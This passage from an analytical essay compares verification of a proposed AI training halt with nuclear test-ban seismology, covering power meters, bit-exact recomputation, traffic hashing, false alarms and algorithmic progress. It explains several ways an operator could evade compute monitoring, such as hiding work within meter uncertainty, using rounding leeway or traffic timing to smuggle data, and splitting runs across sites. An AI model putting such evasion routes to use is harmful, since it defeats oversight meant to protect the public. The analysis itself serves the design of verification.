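hidden operations, as long as the chip has time to perform them. In the worst case, the meter alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's full capacity for declared work. (The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster kind of arithmetic.) That is an upper limit, but the researchers also constructed a schedule that would hide at least 41%.

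The uncertain energy per operation has the same effect as the uncertain rock constant in the formula for estimating Soviet yields, and calibration helps in both cases. If the verifier can repeat the declared work under known conditions and measure the energy it uses, the limit on hidden work falls to 5.9% under the strictest rules the researchers considered. If the same share held for a large data centre with 10,000 H100s, the hidden work could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 20 days.

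### Repeating the reported work

MIRI proposes checking declared chips by recomputation, which is a more direct method. The operator records the chips' inputs and outputs, and the verifier reruns a random sample of the recorded computations.

Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back down each time, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. An AI chip does huge numbers of additions, in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests it is handling at once. Recomputing honestly reported work therefore often gives a slightly different answer. If the verifier accepts approximate matches, an operator can use the leeway to smuggle out information or to conceal changes that free up computing capacity for other work.

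*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that these differences are mostly not random. Repeated runs matched to the last bit if they used the same model of chip, software, number format, division of work between chips and number of simultaneous requests. Most of these conditions rarely change, so the operator would have to log only one extra number each time the model runs. The exceptions were a few compressed models whose software adds numbers in whatever order they arrive.

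Cankaya also wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and predicts every bit of the results from several Nvidia chips, so a verifier would not need the same chips as the operator. Most tests of the program covered single parts of a model with 4 billion parameters, but one covered a complete pass through it. When results are matched exactly, rounding errors become evidence of which chips and software the operator really used.

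Exact matching suits a halt that allows inference and bans training, since inference would be most of the declared work. If the rules also allowed some training, inspectors would need a way to check that too. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for auditing fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. The system divides the training into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model for a few steps, and saves the numbers at the edges of each block. An auditor can then repeat any block without repeating the whole run. For models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the record-keeping added 11% to 36% to the training time.

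Jin and colleagues designed the system for customers who do not fully trust a cloud company, and it accepts approximate matches. An inspector facing a hostile state would want a stricter system.

Checking a random sample works well if enough of the record is false. If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is about

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

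If 10% of the records are false, ten checks have a 65% chance of finding a false one, but the chance falls to 10% if only 1% are false. For a given false share, the number of checks needed does not grow with the size of the data centre. If 0.1% of the records are false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding one, whether there are a million records or a trillion. But the same share amounts to more hidden computing in a bigger data centre. In one with 100,000 chips, 0.1% is the work of 100 chips, which could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in ten months.

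Recomputation also can't detect work that the operator left out of the records. It can confirm that a chip did the reported work, but the verifier needs other evidence that the chip did nothing else.

### Fingerprints of network traffic

One way to catch omitted work is to monitor the data leaving a data centre. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed a device that sits on every cable between the centre's chips and the outside. It calculates a hash, a short number that works as a fingerprint, for each piece of data that passes. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody can practically reconstruct the data from it.

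The verifier keeps the hashes of the data, which stays with the operator. The verifier then picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which recomputes the work. The operator cannot invent a harmless record later, because it would not match the hash. The inspectors never see the data, which protects the operator's secrets.

A secret training run could still happen inside such a data centre, but its owner would struggle to use the resulting model. To use it elsewhere, the owner would have to send it out through the monitored cables, and a model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. If the owner used it inside the data centre, its answers would not match those the verifier recomputed with the declared model.

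The hardest part is building a device that both sides trust, since either might suspect the other of tampering with its chips. Cankaya and colleagues avoid needing a shared trusted chip by splitting the light in the optical cables, so that each side can check the hashes itself. The device also rewrites routine parts of the traffic and evens out its timing, because an operator could hide messages in either.

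This is still a design, and Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The scheme also relies on inspectors having searched the building well enough to rule out any other cable or transmitter connecting it to the outside. Data carried out on a disk would also bypass the device.

### The Amodo and Lucid pilots

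Two companies are trying to combine these pieces. Amodo, the hardware firm that cites Project Vela as its model, is building a recomputation pilot on a rack of H200 chips. Taps record the network traffic, and software recomputes some of the results using DiFR, a statistical method that allows for small rounding differences. Amodo also works on hashing network data, analysing power use and proving that a chip's memory has been wiped. It provided the H200 for the experiments by Kimpson and by Gargiulo and Kulp, which makes the two studies less independent. Other H200s, or larger groups of them, might behave differently.

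Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing whether such methods still work under attack. *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a site inside a government-funded research institute, where the computers continue to do their normal work. The institute's own team attacks the verification equipment and decides what to test, without showing Lucid the plan in advance. The two sides agree on the rules for publication before testing begins, and the published results will include any failures.

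This independence matters because most people in the field want verification to succeed. Cankaya and Rahman, for example, work at MIRI, which campaigns for a halt. In 1959 each government's scientists interpreted the seismic data in the way that suited their side.

Lucid Computing is also inviting researchers to test equipment in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California. The offer suggests how small the field is. According to the company's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the site has one cabinet, and Lucid cannot guarantee that it will contain any AI chips.

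### False alarms on 100,000 chips

One false alarm in 8.8 hours sounds harmless. But if every chip in a data centre with 100,000 chips had its own monitor, and each raised false alarms at that rate, inspectors would receive

100,000 / 8.8 ≈ 11,000

false alarms an hour. The true figure could be very different, because nobody can estimate a rate accurately from one event. If false alarms happen independently, a single alarm in 8.8 hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with anything from one alarm every two weeks to one every hour and a half.

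The experiment also included very little busy time, although a commercial data centre tries to keep its chips busy. The chip was idle for almost all of the 8.8 hours, and the false alarm happened while it was idle. It generated text for only 28 minutes, with no false alarms, which Kimpson calculates is consistent with a rate of up to 6.3 an hour.

The table compares these rates with the number of small earthquakes that a test-ban network has to sort.

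| Events to sort | Number per hour |
|---|---|
| Earthquakes worldwide, magnitude 3.0 or more | 7 |
| Earthquakes worldwide, magnitude 2.5 or more | 19 |
| False alarms from 100,000 chips, lowest plausible rate | 300 |
| False alarms from 100,000 chips, observed rate | 11,000 |
| False alarms from 100,000 chips, highest plausible rate | 63,000 |
| False alarms from 100,000 busy chips, Kimpson's upper limit | 630,000 |

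At the observed rate, one data centre would produce nearly 600 times as many false alarms as there are earthquakes of magnitude 2.5 or more worldwide. The detector that uses the chips' own readings would do no better. Rahman and Tajdari report that it wrongly flagged about 3% of the half-minute periods in which no training was running, so on 100,000 chips it would wrongly flag about 3,000 at any given moment.

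A computer, rather than an inspector, could respond to each alarm by recomputing the last minute of the flagged chip's reported work. Checking 11,000 alarms an hour this way would take about 190 chips, or 0.2% of the data centre.

A verifier could also pool the alarms, because a large training run uses many chips at once. If the verifier divides the chips into groups of 1,000 and each false alarm lasts ten seconds, an average group would have 0.3 false alarms at any moment. If the alarms are independent and the verifier acts only when at least five chips in a group have active alarms at the same time, the whole data centre would produce three or four false alarms an hour. If the verifier requires ten chips, there would be about one every 160 years. A real training run on 1,000 chips should set off nearly all of the monitors in its group.

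The weak point in this calculation is the assumption that errors are independent. A software update could change the current on every chip at once, and Kimpson's test with the missing idle recordings suggests that the monitors might then stay in alarm until someone recorded a new reference. Pooling removes random errors but not errors with a common cause, such as the use of the wrong rock formula in the dispute over Soviet yields.

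A single meter for each data centre would produce far fewer alarms. At the simulated false-alarm rate of 0.1% a day, the world's 500 or so data centres above 10 megawatts would produce about 180 false alarms a year. This is ten times the number of unexplained events that American experts expected in 1988 from a network of stations outside the Soviet Union, but a verifier could investigate that many by asking for the operators' records and recomputing them. The next step is to test the method on real meters.

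### Compared with seismology in 1959 and 1996

AI researchers already have better data than seismologists had in 1959, when the dispute over the Geneva network was based largely on data from two American explosions. They can produce as many examples of training as their budget allows. Kimpson and Gargiulo and Kulp have published their recordings, so a Chinese laboratory could analyse them or repeat the experiments on its own chips.

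In other ways the field is still close to where test-ban seismology was in 1959. The largest of these experiments used eight chips, while a run at MIRI's limit would take a month on 1,000 chips. The estimates for whole data centres come from a simulation or from scaling up the results for one chip. The American estimates of 1959 also extrapolated from very little data and were far too pessimistic, but the AI estimates could be wrong in either direction.

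By 1996 seismologists had recorded hundreds of nuclear explosions, knew which methods failed in which places, and were testing a worldwide network daily. AI verification has nothing comparable, and Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the people working on it as "a small group of engineers". In a December survey, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), who does not claim to be an expert, judges that the tools are not ready to deploy. If a treaty paused training today, data centres would therefore probably have to be switched off until better tools allowed them to run again.

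Research on telling permitted from prohibited computing is probably closest to where test-ban seismology was in the early 1960s, when Project Vela's first arrays seemed able to detect explosions too small for them to identify reliably. AI researchers also have promising instruments, but they don't yet know how small a violation those instruments would catch in a working data centre.

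## Where the comparison fails for software

MIRI's draft treaty limits the compute used to train a model as a proxy for what the model can do afterwards, which is what the treaty's supporters fear. Compute is only one input to that. A test ban is more direct because it forbids explosions, which seismometers record. A kiloton is also a fixed unit, so a seismologist checking the 150-kiloton limit in 1990 was looking for the same event as in 1976.

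A test ban also works partly through a proxy, since one reason to ban tests was that they lead to better weapons. The established nuclear powers eventually learned to get much of what they needed from laboratory experiments and computer models, but that took decades, while the relation between compute and capability can shift noticeably within a year. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that even if a verifier proved that a developer stayed below a given number of operations, governments would still need a separate analysis of whether the limit dealt with the danger.

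### Better algorithms make the same model cheaper

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. To estimate how fast this happens, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F like this:

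C = k log F + b

Here log is the natural logarithm, k is the gain from extra compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. To find k, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models of one generation share the same training methods. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of

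e<sup>0.297/0.168</sup> ≈ 6

At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP does after two years what once took 3.6 × 10²⁵.

The estimate is rough because the three generations of Llama gave different values of k, which put the gain anywhere from none to fiftyfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a gain of two to six times a year, and Scher and colleagues use three. But even a threefold annual gain compounds to ninefold in two years.

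Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. California and New York use 10²⁶ FLOP to decide which models their frontier AI laws cover, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's article, and Anthropic has been asking since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. Two of the four halt proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would ban only training above 10²⁷ FLOP, so they would not have stopped any of these models even if they had been in force all year.

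The word "most" doesn't rule out that the strongest models used more. Vladimir Nesov makes this point in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), and uses a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for one of them. Even a run just under 10²⁶ FLOP would keep 29,000 H100s busy for 100 days and draw about 46 megawatts, and a verifier should find a data centre of that size fairly easily. So the chips still matter for verification today, even if the legal thresholds are set at the wrong level.

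### Gains that need no large training run

Developers typically train a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how bad its predictions are. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, such as mathematics problems, and the developer adjusts it to make success more likely. The table gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as 机器之心 reports them. The capability score is Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks.

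| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after the first stage and from the shift to models that reason at length before answering.

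A treaty can cover reinforcement learning by counting its compute, and MIRI's draft sets a lower limit for further training of an existing model. Inference is harder to cover. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer. A model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each take

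2 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

which is one 500,000th of MIRI's training limit. A halt that lets people keep using existing models would allow this anyway.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan relies on training remaining the main route to better AI. If a model could substantially automate AI development, they say, governments would have to control inference as well as training. That condition may already be partly met. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) interprets evidence from Anthropic as showing that AI has at least doubled the company's pace of progress. If Cotra is right, a halt that leaves today's models running would allow them to continue automated AI research, including work on better algorithms.

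Every use of a model takes chip time, so a verifier who has located the chips could limit the total amount of inference. But to forbid only the dangerous uses, inspectors would have to look at what people ask the models to do, which is much more intrusive than checking that nobody is training.

### Limiting something other than compute

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers agree on limits based on perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as unsure of the next token as someone guessing a coin toss. Developers would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. Unlike a compute count, perplexity reflects better algorithms, because they improve the model's predictions.

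A limit on loss set at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Companies also split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss they report per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 12. A company that splits the passage into 12 tokens reports a loss of 1 per token, while one that splits it into 16 reports 0.75.

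Kaplan also objects that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no commercial cost, since customers don't pay for low loss. A cap on pretraining might also push developers towards smaller models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be harder to align. The 1963 treaty had a similar side effect, moving nuclear tests underground.

Perplexity also can't reveal a training run that a country has hidden, because nobody can measure it without the model. Compute is a poor measure of danger but a fairly good guide to where to look, because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, which a verifier can search for before training starts.

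### Copies and late discovery

A nuclear test is usually one step in a long programme, so a government that discovers a rival's first secret test may still have years to respond, but a secret training run ends with the finished product. A 10-gigabit connection can send a 200-gigabyte model in under three minutes. Someone who copies the model needs only suitable chips to run it, while someone who steals a bomb design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium. The model fits into the memory of three H100s, and MIRI's draft doesn't require clusters that small to be registered.

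Suppose a verifier has a 5% chance each month of discovering a secret programme. It would have an 84% chance of discovering nuclear testing that went on for three years, but only a 5% chance of discovering a training run that lasted one month. Daley treats whether detection would come soon enough to be useful as a basic question for any agreement on declaring training runs. Scher and colleagues conclude that a halt has to begin before anyone has trained a dangerous model.

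Interrupting a run partway through helps less than one might expect, because capability depends on the logarithm of compute. By the formula of Ho and colleagues, stopping a run halfway costs the developer

0.168 × log 2 ≈ 0.12

units of capability, while the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56. Stopping it after a tenth of the work costs 0.39 units. An interrupted run is probably worse than a smaller one planned from the start, so the true cost may be somewhat higher. Still, for 1,000 chips that need 29 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, inspectors who want to make a large difference have about three days.

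At a declared site, inspectors might be able to stop a training run before the model is copied. Kimpson's monitor on a single chip typically detected hidden training within seconds, and inspectors already in the building could act the same day. Monitoring during training therefore addresses the copying problem well where the verifier knows about the chips. For hidden chips, the verifier has to rely on deterrence and on the fact that running thousands of copies of a model takes far more hardware than storing one.

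### Many sites, and ideas without a trace

A developer can also spread a training run over many places. Parshall estimated how many American sites inspectors would have to search to find a run split among 16-chip clusters, but the estimates assume a fixed amount of compute. The table below adjusts them for a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency. It starts with a run of 10²⁶ FLOP and shows what an equally capable model would require in later years, assuming the developer always has two years to finish.

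| Start of the run | FLOP needed | 16-chip clusters | Share of sites to visit | Inspections per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10²⁶ | 131 | 2.3% | 2,600 |
| In one year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 22 | 13% | 15,000 |
| In two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 4 | 53% | 62,000 |
| In three years | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1 | 95% | 112,000 |

By the third year, the run fits in a single small cluster and no longer exceeds MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, although it would still need the inspectors' approval. One year of sixfold progress would also cancel the fivefold increase in sites that MIRI expects its limit on clusters' memory to cause.

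The usual reply is that frontier AI still takes a great many chips and that governments can find nearly all of them. *Introducing Plan A*, which summarises a proposal for an American and Chinese slowdown, estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The missing 1.5% matters more as algorithms improve. Epoch AI counts about 20 million frontier chips, so 1.5% would be 300,000 chips, which could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in ten days if each matched an H100. But they would be scattered among many owners, so no single cheater could use them all.

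Plan A would also make algorithmic advances public, on the assumption that every cluster large enough to use them is monitored. backslashN fears that the modest compute behind the 2026 Claude models undermines this assumption, and another commenter infers that the pause could not last as long as its designers hoped. Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need.

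MIRI, by contrast, would ban the research. Scher and colleagues worry about both steady progress and sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at their rate of threefold a year. Steady progress would give governments some warning that the limits were becoming too loose, but a jump might give them almost none. A completely different method of building AI might need so little compute that chip monitoring would hardly matter.

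A new training method leaves no physical trace until somebody uses it, so MIRI's draft relies mainly on people who might disclose the research. The draft also lists approved methods for medium-sized runs, so an unfamiliar method in one of those runs would be evidence of banned research. This makes it harder to benefit from a forbidden idea at a declared site, but a developer could keep the idea out of inspected runs.

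The plan also depends on few people having the right skills. David Luan, the head of Amazon's AGI research lab, estimated in 2025 that there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a very large compute budget to develop a frontier model. Inspectors could keep track of a group that size. But the more research AI does by itself, the fewer experts a secret project needs. Test-ban seismology is no precedent here, because the bans never forbade weapons scientists to work on new designs.

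### Three years of full compliance

The problem with a proxy shows most clearly when nobody cheats. Imagine a country that accepts a fixed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, declares every chip and never trains above the limit, but is free to improve its algorithms. Let F be the compute behind the best models when the halt begins, L the limit, and g the yearly gain in efficiency. A legal run matches those models after

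t = log(F/L) / log g

years. The table takes Nesov's 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for F. The last column shows how far the limit would have to fall within three years to hold legal models at the level that 10²⁴ FLOP buys now.

| Yearly gain | What a 10²⁴ run equals after three years, in today's FLOP | Years until a legal run matches the best models of 2026 | Limit needed after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 5.2 | 3.7 × 10²² |
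| 6 times | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.2 | 4.6 × 10²¹ |
| 9 times | 7.3 × 10²⁶ | 2.6 | 1.4 × 10²¹ |

At a sixfold gain, the country's new models would nearly match the best models of 2026 after three years. Since people could still use the old models, the country would have gained little from the new ones. So a low limit gains time even if it never changes, but a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP doesn't, because it is already above F.

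The country could probably get further by improving the models it already had. MIRI's draft would let it use up to 10²³ FLOP for further training with the inspectors' approval, and sets no limit on inference. Inspectors could then truthfully report three years of full compliance even though the country's AI had improved. Similarly, both superpowers obeyed the partial test bans of 1963 and 1974 and kept developing weapons.

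Governments could lower the limit as algorithms improve, and MIRI's draft allows for this. But at a sixfold gain, the limit would have to fall within three years to what one H100 can compute in four and a half months. The price of a given level of chip performance also falls by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Scher and colleagues expect that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those. Lowering the limit might therefore work for a few years, but they want a halt that could last for decades.

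All of this assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate, and the recent evidence is mixed. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects that this was a one-off catch-up, in which OpenAI applied two years of research at once after failing to scale up pretraining. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that measures of capability have not sped up as much.

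Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, gives the best reason to expect slower progress during a halt. Some new algorithms may only emerge, or only help, at larger scales, so progress could slow considerably if training runs stopped growing. Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test this and assumed that the gains were the same at every scale. If the gains are smaller below 10²⁴ FLOP, the law-abiding country will progress more slowly than the table's estimates, and a ban on research would slow it further. At a twofold yearly gain, its new models would need about eight years to catch up instead of three. How long a fixed limit stays useful depends heavily on how much governments can slow research, and limits on research are the hardest part of a halt to verify.

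## Where the comparison fails for dual-use chips and secret facilities

Even if algorithms stopped improving, so that a fixed compute limit stayed a good guide to what a new model could do, a verifier would still have to find out what the chips were computing. The same data centre may serve researchers, paying customers, an army and an intelligence agency, so inspectors looking for banned training could also learn a lot about its other work. Test-ban seismologists rarely faced this problem, because they could do most of their work from another country.

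### Which technologies states can agree to limit

Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, but states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. Vaynman and Volpe, in *Dual Use Deception*, explain part of the difference with two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use. It is high if the military and civilian versions look different, come from different production lines, operate in different places and take a long time to convert from one to the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

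A verifier has to inspect a technology more closely when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart. If the technology is also widely used, closer inspection reveals more secrets unrelated to the treaty. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone", where any inspection thorough enough to detect cheating reveals too much. They rated 24 weapon technologies, some in more than one period, for a total of 29 cases. Only one of the five cases in the dead zone led to an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention. They count 23 of the 29 cases as strong support for their theory, but they assigned the ratings themselves.

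| Technology | Can an outsider tell banned from permitted use? | Other uses | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles in silos | Yes, by satellite | Few | Limits from the 1970s, at first without inspections |
| Nuclear tests | Usually, unless small or hidden | Few | Bans, monitored mostly from far away |
| Production of nuclear material | Only with inspectors | Few | A treaty with intrusive inspections |
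| Biotechnology | Hardly | Very many in industry | A ban without inspections |
| AI data centres | The building often, the computing only with access | Very many | Nothing yet |

The rows for nuclear tests and AI data centres apply the two properties to cases that Vaynman and Volpe did not rate. Their study leaves out components such as microprocessors, but they expect AI to fall into the dead zone. Daley places large AI data centres between missile silos and biotechnology, because thousands of chips, with their power and cooling, make a visible industrial site even when the work inside is hard to identify.

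*If you can't trust then verify* compares chips with fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a bomb, since in both cases a verifier can track one scarce input. The comparison works well for distinguishability, which is how easily military use can be told from civilian use, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. It works less well for integration, which is how widely a technology is used across a country's military and economy. Inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces, which Vaynman and Volpe think helps explain why states let them in. In 1967 West German officials worried that inspectors would pass industrial secrets to the Soviet Union, but they worried only about secrets related to nuclear technology.

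Vaynman and Volpe are also pessimistic about a different task, telling military AI from civilian AI, which might require access to the algorithms. A halt would forbid large training runs for everyone, so inspectors would not need to know what a model was for. They would need to tell training from inference, and the experiments of 2026 suggest that they often could with access to the chips or the power supply. This makes AI more distinguishable than Vaynman and Volpe expect, but the facilities would still hold just as many secrets.

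Military and civilian uses of a technology can also become easier to tell apart. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s the missiles stood in underground silos and the space rockets did not, so the United States could stop asking for inspections. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), Vaynman and Volpe propose creating such differences on purpose. Leading states and companies would form an "AI cartel" that made military systems recognisable, for example by giving them separate hardware. For a halt, the equivalent might be to run inference on chips that are bad at training, but that would mean replacing a great many chips.

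### Peaceful nuclear explosions and mine blasts

Test-ban negotiators also faced a dual-use problem. The Soviet Union used nuclear explosions to put out burning gas wells and create underground storage, and the United States experimented with similar ideas. An explosion that hollows out a storage cavity shakes the ground in the same way as a warhead test, so seismologists can estimate its yield but cannot determine its purpose. The cavity might also help to hide a later test, as a cavity at Azgir did in 1976.

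Negotiators spared verifiers from having to judge whether a nuclear explosion was peaceful or a weapons test by applying the same rules to both. The 1976 treaty gave peaceful explosions the same limit as weapons tests, and the 1996 treaty banned both. The ban did little economic harm because hardly any industry depended on nuclear explosions.

Banning an activity regardless of its purpose can mean giving up far too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, point out that the great powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have made limits on armies easier to monitor by banning the manufacture of all motor vehicles, including civilian ones. An AI halt falls between that ban and the 1996 treaty. Like the treaty, it would apply regardless of purpose, stopping a large training run meant for medicine as well as one meant for weapons. That would mean giving up much more than peaceful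 nuclear explosions, but much less than AI altogether, because people could keep using existing models.

Industry sets off millions of tons of explosives a year, so nobody proposed banning mine blasts. Seismologists were lucky that few of these blasts look like nuclear tests, and countries could announce in advance the ones that do.

Under a halt, inference would be the counterpart of mine blasting, a widespread, permitted activity that resembles the forbidden one. However, a nuclear test at a mine requires a nuclear device, while a chip running inference can switch to training within seconds. One visit to a data centre is therefore weak evidence of what its chips will do the following week. Mining companies also had no reason to make their blasts look like nuclear tests, whereas a data centre operator who was cheating would have a strong incentive to disguise training as inference.

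### What inspectors learn besides compliance

Two rivals could both save money by limiting their arms, and each could prove its compliance by letting inspectors go anywhere. Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to this because inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war or an arms race.

They put this into a model in which one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Let λ be the chance that a period of secret work succeeds, k the cost of the work, and G the gain from success. Let S be the most that the deal can offer the first state for complying, which it loses if it cheats and the other side finds out. Let τ be the chance that the monitor notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, cheating does not pay as long as

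[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the expected loss. The cheater loses S if the monitor notices a failed attempt, or if the work succeeds, because everyone then knows about the new weapon. For example, with k = 1, S = 10 and G = 40, the monitor must notice at least 22% of failed attempts if the secret work has a 10% chance of success in each period, and at least 63% if the chance is 20%. Faster cheating therefore requires closer monitoring, which matters for AI because a secret training run may take only a month.

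Access can also undermine a deal if it gives the monitoring state so large an advantage that it does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal. An agreement that relies on access is possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough access to deter cheating. With AI, the speed of training increases the access needed, and the value of what is in the data centre reduces the access that the state can safely allow.

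Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's starkest example. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. The disputed sites included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the offices of the service that had hidden the weapons and also handled his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq still had weapons to hide.

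A state may also want to hide weakness. In the early 1930s Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how little war material it had, which a minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". A government with fewer AI chips than its rivals think might resist a count for the same reason.

Coe and Vaynman's theory explains only part of the test-ban story. Soviet fear of spying was a large part of the dispute over whether to allow three or seven inspections. But by 1980 the Soviet Union had tentatively accepted inspections and foreign seismic stations, and the Reagan administration still refused to resume the talks because it wanted to keep testing. Coe and Vaynman reply to such cases that hawks can block an agreement only because the inspections that would satisfy them are too dangerous for the other side. That doesn't fit the Reagan administration, which thought tighter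 limits were against the national interest.

### Why seismologists mostly avoided the problem

A distant seismic record shows when and where an explosion happened and roughly how big it was, but almost nothing about the weapon's design. The verifier can therefore get evidence of a violation without learning the most valuable secrets, and the country that tested cannot withhold the evidence.

The risk of exposing secrets returned whenever instruments had to be closer to the test. CORRTEX required foreigners to drill a hole about ten metres from a nuclear device. In 1986 the State Department kept Soviet seismologists out of Nevada, even though the seismologists only wanted to choose sites for their stations. Even so, a seismometer 200 km from a test site reveals far less than a visitor inside the site would learn.

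Heat and electricity use can reveal a large data centre from outside, but to identify the work done there, a verifier needs access to the building, its network, its power supply or its chips. That access could also expose secrets. Daley's examples include how fast a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a leading company organises its training.

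### How better analysis could make agreement harder

Better software can ease the problem by detecting cheating from less data, but Daley argues that it can also make the problem worse, because the same software can work out other things from the same data. A series of compliance reports may show how often a company runs experiments, and records of outages may show how reliable a country's computing is. Someone who combines these with satellite pictures, job advertisements and scientific papers might work out when the next model is due. The inspected state also has to consider what future AI systems could extract from records that the verifier stores today.

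Daley expects this to set off a loop:

1. The inspected state fears such inferences and hands over less data.
2. The verifier becomes less sure that the state is complying.
3. Opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand a higher standard of verification.
4. The higher standard requires more access, which makes the inspected state more afraid of spying.

In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, better analysis reduces both the access a verifier needs to catch a cheater and the access the inspected state can safely allow. Agreement becomes easier if the first falls faster and harder if the second does, but nobody has measured either for AI. The United States did learn more about Soviet weapons as seismic analysis improved, but the Soviet Union could hardly respond by restricting access, because it could not stop seismic waves from leaving the country.

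Daley gives no case in which better analysis wrecked an agreement, and Coe and Vaynman describe a case of the opposite. Spy satellites made the first missile limits possible in the 1970s because each side could count the other's silos without sending inspectors. But satellites, like distant seismometers, work without the monitored country's permission, so this case is weak evidence about monitoring that requires it.

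### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley's remedy is to require "filterability", meaning that the monitoring equipment should make it possible to separate evidence of compliance from everything else, instead of relying on inspectors' promise to ignore what they see. The inspected side should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Engineers should also test how much information leaks when a verifier asks many questions or combines the answers with other sources. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that the approach would work against a state.

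Daley's warning applies less to a halt than to the kind of treaty Daley has in mind. Under that treaty, both countries continue to train large models and declare each run, so the reports reveal a schedule. Under a halt, an honest operator would report every time that no banned training had taken place, which would reveal nothing new. Even if a spy found a way to hide a message in these reports, one yes-or-no answer an hour carries only 8,760 bits a year. Stealing a 200-gigabyte model (1.6 × 10¹² bits) that way would take about 180 million years.

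The verifier could learn secrets from the data behind the answer, and from the additional data it will want to see after a false alarm. Hashes help with the first problem because the owner keeps all the data except the few pieces that a sealed facility checks. The number and timing of the hashes could still show how busy a data centre is, unless the equipment also disguises that.

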